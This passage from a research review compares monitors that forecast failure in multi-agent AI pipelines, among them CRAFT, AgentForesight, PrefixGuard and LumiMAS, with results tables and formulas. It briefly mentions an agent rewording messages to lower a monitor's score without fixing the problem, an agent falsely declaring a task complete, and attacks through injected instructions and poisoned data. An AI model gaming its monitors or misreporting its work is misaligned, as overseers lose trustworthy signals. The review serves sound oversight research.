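| Question words, such as "why" | 43.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
| Reasoning words, such as "because" | 61.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Emphasis, such as "actually" | 42.5% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

These differences are statistically significant but modest, and agents use the same language in ordinary work. For example, all four of the reviewer's rejections in the date-parsing log contain "not".

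Coding agents run into several of the causes of derailment found in the threads. Trouble began with a failing tool or an error message in 23% of threads, a technical disagreement in 20% and a misunderstanding in 17%. But people reacted with emotion. Of the derailment comments labeled for tone, 43% expressed bitter frustration and 23% impatience. If an agent calmly tries again after the same error message, it won't show these warning signs.

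### Forecasting from a summary of the argument

Imran and colleagues prompted existing language models in two steps instead of training a forecaster. They adapted the summaries of interaction that Hua and colleagues had developed for Reddit. In the first step, the model answers a list of simpler questions about what each person wants, how they argue, how the tone changes and what triggers tension, and then writes a summary. In the second, the model receives only this summary and estimates the probability that the thread will turn toxic.

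The table compares this method with CRAFT at several thresholds. The false positive rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Method | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 0.580 |
| CRAFT | 0.5 | 52% | 28% | 0.551 |
| CRAFT | 0.7 | 35% | 8% | 0.476 |
| Earlier summary prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 60% | 1% | 0.747 |
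| New summary prompt, Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.3 | 86% | 4% | 0.901 |
| New summary prompt, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 82% | 8% | 0.852 |
| Alarm for every thread | – | 100% | 100% | 0.606 |

CRAFT's best F1 is lower than that of a monitor that always raises an alarm. Yuan and colleagues could not train CRAFT on GitHub because they had no collection of unlabeled GitHub conversations to pre-train it on, so Imran and colleagues probably used a version trained on another site. CRAFT's results fit the pattern in Yuan and colleagues' tests, where a transferred model can still rank conversations to some extent but needs a new threshold.

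The prompting results are impressive, but the test was easier than live monitoring because the model made only one prediction per thread, right before any toxic comment. Imran and colleagues left out 34 threads that turned toxic without warning. If the best version missed all 34, its recall would fall from 86% to 71%. The researchers had also studied the same threads before designing the prompt.

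A separate set of 308 GitHub threads, 65 of them toxic, provides a better check. With the same threshold of 0.3, Qwen caught 85% of the toxic threads and wrongly flagged about 7% of the civil ones. Llama did best at 0.5 on this set, so its threshold didn't carry over even from one collection of GitHub threads to another.

This method needs no training data, so an operator could try it on agent logs immediately. It seems poorly suited to detecting stalls, because agents that fail while remaining polite show few changes in tone or triggers of tension. When the researchers removed questions from the prompt one at a time, only removing the questions about these two features made a statistically significant difference.

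The prompt also requires the model to leave out all technical content. A summary of the date-parsing log that followed this instruction would describe a courteous reviewer asking for revisions and a cooperative coder making them, but it would omit the planner's sample row, which is the evidence that the code is wrong.

### One method for dialogues and agents

The best evidence that a method can work on both conversations and agent runs comes from Baidya and colleagues, who built a monitor that predicts whether either will fail. They tested it on three collections of dialogues, which involve customer support, appointment booking and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. They also tested it on two collections of agent runs. In AppWorld, an agent writes code to operate apps such as a payment service, and in ALFWorld, it does household tasks in a world described in text.

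The training data record only whether each run succeeded. Labeling every prefix of a run with the final outcome would count the greeting at the start of a failed support call as an example of failure. Three language models rated how relevant each turn was to the outcome in 100 failures from each collection, as a test of how much this matters.

| Collection | What counts as failure | Turns rated highly relevant | Average position of the first one |
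|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | The problem remains unresolved | 4.7% | 73% of the way through |
| Appointment booking | The conversation breaks down | 5.4% | 84% |
| Charity persuasion | The person declines to donate | 9.0% | 59% |
| AppWorld | The task remains incomplete | 11.3% | 63% |
| ALFWorld | The task remains incomplete | 9.5% | 69% |

A human annotator who rated 50 of the failures found a similar pattern. These ratings show where failure becomes apparent to someone who knows the outcome, but the cause may come much earlier, as in the date-parsing log.

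An agent can fail with few visible signs. In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to take a soap bottle from a cabinet that contained none and got the response "Nothing happens". It continued as if it were holding the bottle, tried to put it on the countertop, got the same response and declared the task complete.

To learn which turns matter from the outcome alone, Baidya and colleagues used multiple instance learning, which treats a run as a collection of turns with a single shared label. One network gives each turn $k$ a risk score $s_k$ between 0 and 1. Another gives it a weight $\pi_k$, and the weights in a run add up to 1. The prediction for a run of $n$ turns is

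$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k s_k.$$

Suppose three turns have risk scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The prediction is 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.72 = 0.75, almost all of it from the last turn. Training adjusts both networks to bring such predictions closer to the recorded outcomes. The model can fit a failed run by giving one bad turn a high weight, without treating the greeting as a sign of failure.

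The weights depend on the complete run, which a live monitor doesn't have, so another network learns to estimate each turn's weight from the prefix. The monitor keeps the ten largest contributions so far and combines them with the prediction of a simpler model trained on labeled prefixes. The simpler model tends to react earlier, but the weighted turns give more accurate evidence.

### Choosing between early and accurate alarms

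A separate policy decides when to raise the alarm. Its setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much accuracy matters compared with speed. If $L$ is a fixed length that about 90% of runs in the collection do not exceed, stopping at turn $t$ costs

$$\alpha \cdot [\text{wrong prediction}] + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{t}{L},$$

where the bracket is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a mistake costs 0.9, and waiting for half of $L$ costs 0.05. Waiting that long is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a mistake by at least 6 percentage points. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it would have to lower the chance by 50 points.

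The policy starts by imitating a simple threshold rule and then improves by reinforcement learning across many values of $\alpha$. An operator can then change $\alpha$ without retraining anything. But the formula penalizes false alarms and missed failures equally, so an operator whose pipeline rarely fails would probably need to change the penalties and retrain the policy.

The next table shows each approach's highest accuracy across all settings, regardless of how early its alarms came. The LLM judge estimates the chance of failure after every turn. For each collection, its results come from whichever of three leading late-2025 models performed best.

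| Collection | Always predict the more common outcome | Simple prefix model | Full system | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 50.2% | 69.5% | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| Appointment booking | 66.7% | 68.9% | 80.8% | 72.7% |
| Charity persuasion | 53.6% | 64.7% | 77.5% | 71.6% |
| AppWorld | 59.8% | 74.8% | 78.8% | 78.5% |
| ALFWorld | 67.4% | 92.5% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The full system improves on the simple model by 12 to 18 points in the dialogues but only 2 to 4 in the agent runs, so the more elaborate parts of the method may matter less for agents. Both models also receive the turn number, so some of their accuracy may come from long runs failing more often. The charity result is uncertain because its test set has only 102 conversations.

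The trained monitor's clear advantage over the GPT-5.2 judge is that it is cheaper and faster. Each decision costs less than 0.003 cents and takes 34 to 112 milliseconds, compared with one to three cents and about three to four seconds for GPT-5.2. At the published prices, 10,000 runs a day of 26 turns each, the median length in AppWorld, would cost about $6.50 a day with the monitor and $7,800 with the judge.

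These results are evidence that the training method transfers, but little evidence that a trained model does, because Baidya and colleagues trained a separate monitor for each collection and never tested a dialogue-trained monitor on the agent runs. They also left open how well a monitor works when the agents run on a language model missing from its training data. Each agent run involves a single agent that gets its replies from an app or a simulated room, so the runs include no cases of one agent misunderstanding, ignoring or giving in to another.

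The method doesn't need an enormous amount of data. The charity monitor learned from 813 conversations. A busy pipeline could produce that many runs in hours, but training would also require a reliable record of which runs succeeded.

### Models that are too agreeable, or not agreeable enough

A forecaster trained on human conversations has learned from examples with a normal amount of friction. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models depart from that norm in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*. They gave models 30 turns from real meetings and debates and had them write the next 30, playing all the participants. An LLM judge checked the simulated and real continuations for ten behaviors, including misunderstandings, interruptions, repetition, evasive answers and persistent disagreement.

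When an ordinary prompt asked for human-like conversation, these behaviors were much rarer overall than in human conversations, and they nearly disappeared in some settings. When the prompt listed all ten behaviors and asked for them as often as in the preceding conversation, the models usually produced far too many. The table shows the judge's average collaboration scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, for models writing one turn at a time, as agents in a pipeline do. The human conversations scored 5.7.

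| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt listing the behaviors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

Kamoi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on human conversations. Its score then equaled the human average, but it reached that score by repeating itself far more than people do. In one continuation, the participants of a business meeting said little besides "Exactly", "That's right" and "Okay".

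In this experiment, models imitated people, whereas agents in a pipeline are trying to get work done. The judge also counted evasive answers and unclear statements more than twice as often as human annotators did. Still, the size of the swing suggests that a forecaster trained on human conversations might score almost every conversation in one pipeline as safe, then raise constant alarms in another where a prompt asks for critical feedback. Recalibrating the threshold for each pipeline could fix the overall alarm rate, but it would help detect failures only if failing runs still scored higher than healthy ones.

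Agents' messages also tend to be longer than people's, as in the reference game in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. Chakraborty and colleagues found that comments on Moltbook averaged 68 words, compared with 34 for people's comments on Reddit. A forecaster that associates long messages with heated arguments could wrongly predict derailment in ordinary agent conversations.

Real hostility between agents might also look unfamiliar. In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) used modified language models to write toxic versions of neutral sentences, and found that the models kept reusing a small set of insults. Models trained on this text to remove toxicity performed up to 30% worse than models trained on human examples. Generating artificial quarrels is therefore a risky substitute for collecting real ones.

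### What agents and people have in common

There are also reasons to expect more transfer. Language models learned to write from human text, so an agent that does express frustration will probably use familiar words. Hostility also tends to attract more hostility on Moltbook, as it does among people. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites research that found other similarities between Moltbook and human communities, including activity and popularity concentrated in a small share of accounts and posts.

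That last similarity is weak support for a message-level forecaster. Many systems concentrate attention this way, and the pattern does not help identify which messages come before a failure.

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) is more relevant because it compares how conversations develop. It examined conversations in which people or agents judge someone who isn't present, and found that agents reproduce some features of human gossip, such as passing on information and referring to norms. But once an early reply agreed with a judgment, agents tended not to challenge it, while people more often went on to disagree. Agents reproduced the topics and purposes of gossip better than the back-and-forth, which a forecaster uses to update its estimate.

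The similarities make transfer most plausible for open hostility. A forecaster trained on human conversations could predict stalls only if the cues that precede insults between people also happened to precede wasted work between agents.

### Designing a direct test

An experiment could settle much of this with existing methods. It would use complete logs from pipelines where several agents exchange messages, covering different tasks and language models. It should pair each failed run with a successful one on the same task with the same models, just as *Conversations Gone Awry* paired discussions from the same talk page. Otherwise, a forecaster could score well by recognizing difficult tasks.

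Conversation length also needs to be controlled. In Hernandez and Wilson's puzzles, every failure ran to the 30-turn limit, so a model could learn to predict failure by counting turns. *Hanging in the Balance* avoided a similar problem by pairing conversations of equal length and removing the last three messages.

Each run would need separate labels for hostility and task failure. Human annotators could mark the first hostile message without knowing how the run ended, following Zerhoudi and colleagues, who had two experts label Moltbook posts. A program could check whether the task succeeded. For failed runs, annotators would also mark the decisive error and the first point where a reader could have noticed the stall, since the horizon depends on which one counts as the derailment.

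The experiment would then compare several monitors on the same held-out tasks:

| Monitor | What a good result would show |
|---|---|
| Gemma2 fine-tuned on Reddit, with its original threshold | The trained model transfers as it is |
| The same forecaster with a threshold tuned on agent runs | Its ranking transfers, but its threshold doesn't |
| Gemma2 fine-tuned only on agent runs | The training method transfers |
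| Gemma2 fine-tuned on Reddit and then on agent runs | Human data help, if it beats the version trained only on agents |
| A turn counter and a check of task progress | A language-based forecaster may be unnecessary |
| Monitors built for agents | Sets the standard that a transferred forecaster has to beat |

The last row would include Baidya and colleagues' method, Sun and colleagues' conversation features, and Zhang and colleagues' AgentForesight, which predicts failures in multi-agent systems. If only these methods succeed, the framing is the part of derailment detection worth keeping.

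The comparison should report recall and horizon at a fixed false positive rate, and precision at realistic base rates, rather than accuracy on balanced data, which would be a poor measure. It should also test each monitor on agents running on an unfamiliar language model, because operators change models often.

Researchers could also test whether a forecaster responds to tone or to progress by rewriting each log to be ruder or more polite while keeping every fact, question and decision the same. A good stall detector's estimates should barely change. If they rise sharply for the rude versions, the forecaster is still predicting quarrels rather than stalls.

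The 400 conversations that Hernandez and Wilson collected would be enough for a pilot, which would need at most 12,000 forecasts. About 158 of the conversations failed, so a recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. The 242 successes are too few to measure a low false positive rate precisely. If five of them set off an alarm, the measured rate would be 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. It would take about 2,100 successful runs to measure the false positive rate to within half a point and check it against the 1.4% limit that applies when 2% of runs fail.

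## How do failure monitors built for agents work?

A derailment forecaster in a pipeline would compete with monitors trained directly on agent runs. Most of these monitors process tool calls and results as well as messages. They differ mainly in their training data, which can be annotated mistakes, final outcomes or healthy runs alone.

### An auditor that names the mistake

AgentForesight, built by Zhang and colleagues, works most like a derailment forecaster, because after every turn it either continues or raises an alarm. The alarm also includes the step where the decisive error occurred (which may be earlier than the current one), the agent responsible and the reason.

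No existing dataset had both safe runs and errors labeled by step, so the researchers built AFTraj-2K, which contains 1,158 safe runs and 1,114 unsafe ones. In some runs, two agents solve math problems or write and test code. In others, a manager sends a search agent to find answers. A run counted as safe only if its answer was correct, no tool call failed and an LLM judge found every turn on track.

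The researchers created some of the unsafe runs by replacing one turn of a safe run with a faulty one and keeping the result if the run then failed. In one coding run, the tests passed, but the altered tester reported an off-by-one error that didn't exist and rejected correct code. The other unsafe runs failed naturally. For these, GPT-5.4 was given the correct answer and proposed where each run went wrong. At least two of three further checks then had to confirm that the error was real, decisive and the earliest.

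Based on the published counts, about two thirds of the unsafe runs contain a planted error. Planted errors can be labeled with certainty, but they may be easier to find than errors the agents make themselves.

### Training on the turn where a run goes wrong

The first training stage uses pairs of prefixes that differ by one turn. One stops just before the decisive error, where the right verdict is to continue, and the other includes it, where the right verdict is an alarm. For a prefix $x$ with correct verdict $v^*$ and wrong verdict $v$, the loss is

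$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v^* \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v^* \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong verdict to the correct one.

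In the second stage, the model writes eight verdicts for each prefix, and reinforcement learning favors those with above-average rewards. Correctly continuing earns 1, while a false alarm or a missed error costs 1. A correct alarm that names step $\hat{k}$ when the error was at $k^*$ earns

$$w_s \exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat{k}-k^*)^2}{2\sigma_{\text{step}}^2}\right) + w_a\, r_{\text{agent}},$$

where $r_{\text{agent}}$ scores the named agent and the two weights add up to 1. A guess that is $\sigma_{\text{step}}$ steps off keeps 61% of the credit for location. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as covering what went wrong, where and by whom, but the "what" part only checks that the verdict is well formed and grounded in the run. It doesn't grade the diagnosis.

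Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels located errors nearly as well, but it raised false alarms in 38% of safe runs, compared with 2% for the two-stage model.

### Few false alarms, but late ones

AgentForesight is based on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The table compares it with larger models prompted to do the same job on 163 unsafe and 169 safe test runs. The first column is calculated from the published counts.

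| Monitor | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | Exact step named | First alarm came before the error | At the error or one turn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight | 77% | 2% | 60% | 2% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87% | 43% | 54% | 30% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 68% | 38% | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 86% | 38% | 51% | 47% |

The last two columns are shares of each monitor's alarms on unsafe runs. About half of GPT-4.1's alarms on those runs came before anything decisive had gone wrong. It also flagged nearly as many safe runs as unsafe ones, so most of its apparent recall comes from flagging runs indiscriminately.

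If 2% of runs fail, about 40% of AgentForesight's alarms would be correct at its error rates, compared with 4.3% for the best Reddit forecaster. However, its false positive rate is based on only four false alarms. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%, so the share of correct alarms could be between about 20% and 60%.

The safe runs also contained unusually few errors. Three of the four false alarms came from math runs in which the checking agent made a mistake and then corrected it. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91% of successful debates, so ordinary safe runs could trigger many more false alarms than the ones in this test set did.

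AgentForesight usually raises its alarm after the decisive error, with a median delay of one turn. Dubey, using most of the same dataset, found that 61% of the failed runs ended within three steps of that error, so a one-turn delay would often leave two steps or fewer in which to act.

The researchers also tested AgentForesight on Who&When, an outside collection of 127 failed multi-agent runs. They report that it identified the exact step of the error 57.7% of the time, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages can't come from the same number of runs, because AgentForesight's scores are possible only with a multiple of 26 runs and GPT-4.1's only with a multiple of 21. The researchers probably scored each model only on runs where it raised a usable alarm. For example, AgentForesight could have located the error in 15 of 26 runs and GPT-4.1 in 16 of 42, which would match the published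 percentages even though GPT-4.1 located one more error. Who&When also contains no successful runs, so it can't be used to measure false alarms.

### Newer monitors learn from outcomes alone

By October 2026, other methods had overtaken AgentForesight at predicting whether a run will fail. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them on AFTraj-2K and on StepShield, a set of agent runs annotated for unsafe behavior. The paper's own monitor is a language model with an added prediction head, trained on the beginnings of runs labeled with their final outcomes. The training procedure repeatedly finds small changes to the model's weights that make its predictions worse, then trains the model to predict correctly despite them.

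TRACES tracks how signs of risk develop over a run. SAFE and Hide-and-Seek were originally designed for models that control robots. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter versions of these monitors alongside AgentForesight and two prompted models.

| Monitor | Accuracy, AFTraj-2K | False positive rate at 95% recall, AFTraj-2K | Accuracy, StepShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream2Discern | 91.5% | 32% | 87.5% |
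| Hide-and-Seek | 87.5% | 89% | 69.8% |
| TRACES | 87.1% | 66% | 70.8% |
| SAFE | 85.7% | 56% | 61.7% |
| AgentForesight | 77.1% | 90% | 79.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | 63.9% | 100% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 45.5% | 99% | 65.7% |

Leaving out the weight changes altered accuracy on AFTraj-2K by at most 1.5 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from fine-tuning on outcomes, which are much easier to collect than annotated errors.

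GPT-5.4 helped label AFTraj-2K with access to each complete run and the correct answer. As a live monitor, it had neither and ranked failed runs no better than chance.

AgentForesight's 77% accuracy is also lower than the 87% implied by its original results, apparently on the same 332 test runs. The newer comparison ignores alarms on a run's last step and sets thresholds differently, which may explain the drop. If scoring rules alone can change one model's accuracy by ten points, small differences between papers mean very little.

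### How PrefixGuard turns a trace into a warning

*PrefixGuard* also learns from outcomes, but it doesn't call a language model during a run. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed parser turns each step of the run into a record with fields such as the action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model proposes the parser once, before training.
2. The monitor converts the record into weighted counts of words and word pairs, and a small network assigns it to one of 16 or 32 event types. The network learns these types during training.
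3. A recurrent network, similar in principle to CRAFT's conversation encoder, updates its hidden state with each event and outputs a risk.
4. The monitor raises an alarm when the risk first reaches a threshold, which the researchers set on successful runs to allow about 10% false alarms.

An operator also chooses how far ahead the monitor should look. For a window of $H$ steps, the training label at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps is

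$$p_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the run fails and } T - t \le H \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With $H = 3$, only the last few steps of a failed run count as positive examples, while with no limit every step does. The next table shows how this choice affects the alarms. "Run remaining" is the average share of a failed run still ahead at the first alarm, counting missed failures as zero.

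| Benchmark | Recall, $H=3$ | Run remaining, $H=3$ | Recall, no limit | Run remaining, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 51% | 4% | 66% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 100% | 17% | 88% | 55% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 74% | 6% | 70% | 56% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 96% | 22% | 88% | 62% |

These are true forecasts, and some come very early, but an alarm near the start of a run may only mean that the task is hard. *PrefixGuard*'s test runs are new attempts at tasks that also appear in its training data, so the monitor could learn which tasks usually fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of software fixes, a predictor given only properties of the task, before any agent had started, ranked a success above a failure 84% of the time. An operator can use such a prediction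 to decide which tasks to attempt, but it doesn't show that a particular run has gone wrong.

The event types make alarms easier to inspect. *PrefixGuard* can merge event histories with similar risk into a small diagram of states and trace each run through it. Two runs that tried to restore a customer's picture messaging began the same way. One agent then checked the network mode and fixed the problem. The other repeated its repairs with the phone still on 2G and triggered an alarm at step 13 of 20. However, the recurrent network was slightly more accurate with the raw word counts than with event types.

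### Learning what normal looks like

Some pipelines have few recorded failures to train a monitor on. Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, instead trained a monitor on about 2,000 normal runs of each application. The monitor logs when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model or tool, and details such as duration and token counts.

LumiMAS uses autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. One handles the performance figures, another handles embeddings of the text the agents produce, and a third combines the two compressed versions. For an input $X$ and its reconstruction $X'$, the anomaly score is the mean squared difference over the $N$ numbers in the input:

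$$\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(X_i - X'_i)^2.$$

The networks learned to reconstruct only normal runs, so they should reconstruct unusual ones less accurately. When the anomaly score is high, one language-model agent classifies the anomaly and another identifies the agent that introduced it. The classifier can also dismiss the alarm if it judges the anomaly harmless, which cut false positives by about 60% on average.

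The table shows the combined detector's results before that filtering.

| Failure | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% |
| Bias | 65% | 33% |
| Malicious instructions in the prompt | 84% | 24% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% |
| Poisoned database | 61% | 65% |

The detector had an average recall of 77% and an average false positive rate of 27%. Most of the test failures were attacks, and none was an ordinary misunderstanding between agents. The detector did best when an attack changed how the system ran, for example by sending an agent from one false link to another. It did worse than random guessing on the poisoned database, where the agents carried on as usual with bad information.

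Solomon and colleagues say detection takes under 0.06 seconds, which is the computing time for one decision. They don't report how many messages pass between the start of a failure and the alarm, so the monitor's delay can't be compared with a forecaster's horizon.

Dubey's monitor also learns from healthy runs alone and takes less than a millisecond per step. On AFTraj-2K it ranked failed runs above healthy ones about 75% of the time. But at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, so it could be useless to an operator who wants few false alarms.

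### Checking facts instead of behavior

Simple checks of the work did far better in Dubey's own tests. One check recomputes a total from the tool results the agent received, and another confirms that the agent made every call the task requires. On 120 runs collected after Dubey had fixed the rules, these checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. They resemble running the date-parsing function on the planner's sample row. However, someone has to know in advance what to check.

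*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu et al., 2026) applies a similar idea to conversation. A language model translates each message into operations such as observing, supporting or revising a claim, and ordinary software records which claims depend on which others. If someone withdraws a claim, the software finds every conclusion that relied on it. A new message passes only if all its recorded support still stands.

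This method could catch an agent that keeps working from an assumption its team has dropped. In one scripted scenario, a team chooses software for collaborative editing partly because it expects no long documents. When that assumption changes, the method should reopen this decision but leave an unrelated one about access control alone. He and colleagues wrote the team scenarios themselves, and their measured results are for question answering, so the benefit for agent teams is untested. The method would also miss the fault in the date-parsing log, because nobody there challenges the month-first assumption.

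### Comparing the monitors

| Monitor | Input | Labels needed | What counts as failure | When the alarm comes | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 conversation forecaster | Messages | Whether each conversation ended in an attack | A personal attack | About four messages before it | One pass through a 9-billion-parameter model |
| AgentForesight | Messages, tool calls and results | Step and agent of the decisive error | An error that ruins the run | Usually at the error or one turn later | 1.03 seconds on a data-center GPU |
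| Dream2Discern | Messages, tool calls and results | Final outcomes | A failed task or unsafe behavior | Any step before the last | One pass through a 4- or 8-billion-parameter model |
| PrefixGuard | Actions, tool results and some message text, as word counts | Final outcomes | A failed task | With 40% to 62% of the run left on average, if the window has no limit | A small network update |
| LumiMAS | Agents' text, durations, token and tool counts | Healthy runs, plus some failures to set the threshold | Unusual behavior | Not reported in steps | Under 0.06 seconds per decision |
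| Dubey's monitor | Step text, token probabilities, action data | Healthy runs | Unusual behavior | After the behavior changes | Under a millisecond |

None of these monitors needs the agents' internal activations. Dubey's monitor uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own words, but removing them made almost no difference.

Readers can't use the table to rank the monitors. *PrefixGuard* covers single agents, and its benchmarks have success rates from 22% to 66%, so its results don't show how well it would do on a team of agents that rarely fails. Half of LumiMAS's test runs contain failures that the researchers induced. The papers also define a correct alarm differently. *PrefixGuard* counts any alarm before a failed run's last step as correct, even one raised before anything went wrong, while AgentForesight's main score requires the exact step.

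### What could a conversational signal add?

A conversational signal would be most useful when the recorded actions look normal. In the date-parsing log, the unanswered request for a failing row appears only in the messages, so a monitor limited to actions and errors would have little evidence of a problem except the growing number of revisions.

AgentForesight already processes those messages, so it could in principle detect the unanswered question, or even that 25 can't be a month. The case for a separate signal is stronger for monitors that use little compute. For example, word counts record which words an agent used but not whether it answered the previous message. Dubey's results also suggest that different kinds of monitors can complement each other. A language-model judge caught every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted information, while the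 statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted cases.

To measure the added value, researchers could train the same monitor three times on the same runs. The first version would get only actions, results and errors. The second would also get the messages, and the third would get the conversational features too, such as unanswered questions and ignored corrections. They should again pair failed and successful runs of the same task, and compare them at the same turn. If $Q$ is the set of such pairs and $r_f$ and $r_s$ are the risks of the failed and successful run, the score is

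$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{(f,s) \in Q} \mathbf{1}[r_f > r_s],$$

the share of pairs in which the failed run has the higher risk. An increase from the first version to the second would show that the words help. A further increase in the third would show that tracking how agents respond to each other helps as well.

AFTraj-2K could provide a quick first test, because each planted failure has a safe counterpart on the same task. But the planted errors are mostly bugs, miscalculations and misread results, so the test might show no benefit from conversation even if there is one. A fairer test would use Sun and colleagues' split-information puzzles, where pairs of agents often fail because neither asks for what the other knows.

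## What can be done once an alarm is raised?

An alarm helps only if someone can act on it before the conversation fails. In studies of human discussions, researchers have shown derailment forecasts to people writing comments and to moderators. Operators of agents have more options.

### Showing writers the tension

*Thread With Caution* (Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2022) presents ConvoWizard, the warning tool mentioned earlier. It is a browser extension for Change My View, built on CRAFT. When a user clicks "reply", it shows a red warning if the estimated risk of the conversation so far is above 0.55. It then scores the user's draft every five seconds. The display turns red if the draft would raise the risk, and green if the draft would lower it in a conversation that is already tense. The messages mention only "tension" and don't blame anyone or advise against posting.

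In the first phase of the study, 47 volunteers used the tool for 30 days and completed a survey. In the second, 14 people spent 60 days using a version that was randomly turned on or off for each discussion. The researchers then compared 334 pairs of replies, matching each reply written with the tool to one by the same person in a similarly risky conversation without it. The table shows the results for tense conversations.

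| Measure | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| Average drafting time | 174 seconds | 190 seconds |
| Correlation between time spent on a draft and its estimated risk | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that are questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Drafts became slightly safer as people worked on them with the tool, and slightly riskier without it. The differences are statistically significant. Drafting time also rose with the tool, by 9% in tense conversations and 7% in calm ones. The researchers attribute the extra time to the warnings because the increase in calm conversations was not significant, but the two increases are so close that this is weak evidence.

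The risk scores also come from CRAFT, the model whose feedback the users were watching. One participant avoided words that seemed to trigger the tool, whether or not the message was confrontational. An agent that could see a monitor's score might likewise rephrase its messages until the score dropped, without fixing the underlying problem. The study did not measure whether the conversations ended better.

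In the survey, 77% of participants found the feedback on their drafts at least somewhat useful, and 54% said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. False alarms were a common issue for 62%, and missed tension was for 34%. The participants were volunteers interested in civility, so other users might be less patient. Almost half wanted the tool to be more transparent. One participant had to rethink entire statements because the tool never explained what was wrong with them.

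### What moderators do with a warning

For *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions* (2022), Schluger, Chang and colleagues interviewed nine Wikipedia administrators who moderate talk pages. Wikipedia's rules don't let them block anyone because of a prediction, so they intervene informally. Some join the discussion and steer it back to the topic, which requires an understanding of the subject. Others leave a single neutral comment that addresses each side's concerns, or remind everyone of the rules with a message that can be the same in any discussion.

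Even a friendly reminder can backfire, because editors may assume that the administrator is about to punish them. One administrator had found messages telling people to cool down particularly ineffective. An agent, by contrast, might treat a message that appears to come from a supervisor as an order and abandon a correct position.

The administrators also tried a prototype that ranked live discussions by CRAFT's risk estimate, with arrows for recent changes. Five found both the estimates and the arrows useful for deciding what to watch. Three wanted a summary of each discussion's current state, because discussions had often strayed far from their original topics. Some disagreed with high estimates because they expected an angry editor to leave Wikipedia rather than attack anyone. Moderators also care about editors leaving, but a forecaster trained on attacks doesn't predict that.

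Several administrators wanted to know which comment or person was responsible for the trouble. Some editors follow every civility rule while pressing the same point until someone else loses their temper. Schluger and colleagues advise against using forecasters to assign blame, because these models learn correlations rather than causes.

An operator would face the same problem when deciding which agent to replace. In the date-parsing log, the reviewer keeps rejecting the code while the coder cooperates, so a monitor that flags obstructive agents would probably flag the reviewer. Replacing the reviewer with a more lenient one would get the faulty function approved.

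### Seven ways to respond

The table lists an operator's options, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Response | What it needs from the monitor | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm | A risk estimate | Storage and perhaps some reading time later |
| Warn the agents | An alarm while they can still change course | A few tokens and possibly needless caution |
| Send a corrective message | The specific problem | An agent may change work that was correct |
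| Bring in a mediator | The unresolved point and the messages about it | Extra turns and pressure to agree |
| Return to an earlier point | The step where the trouble began | Lost work and a new chance to fail |
| Replace an agent | The agent that caused the trouble | Lost context, and possibly the loss of a useful critic |
| Stop and call a person | Few false alarms and a readable explanation | A delayed run and the person's time |

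How much harm an intervention can do before it stops being worthwhile depends on the monitor's precision, $P$. If the intervention rescues a share $r$ of the failing runs it reaches and ruins a share $b$ of the healthy ones, the average number of runs saved per alarm is

$$P r - (1 - P) b.$$

This is positive only if

$$b < \frac{P r}{1 - P}.$$

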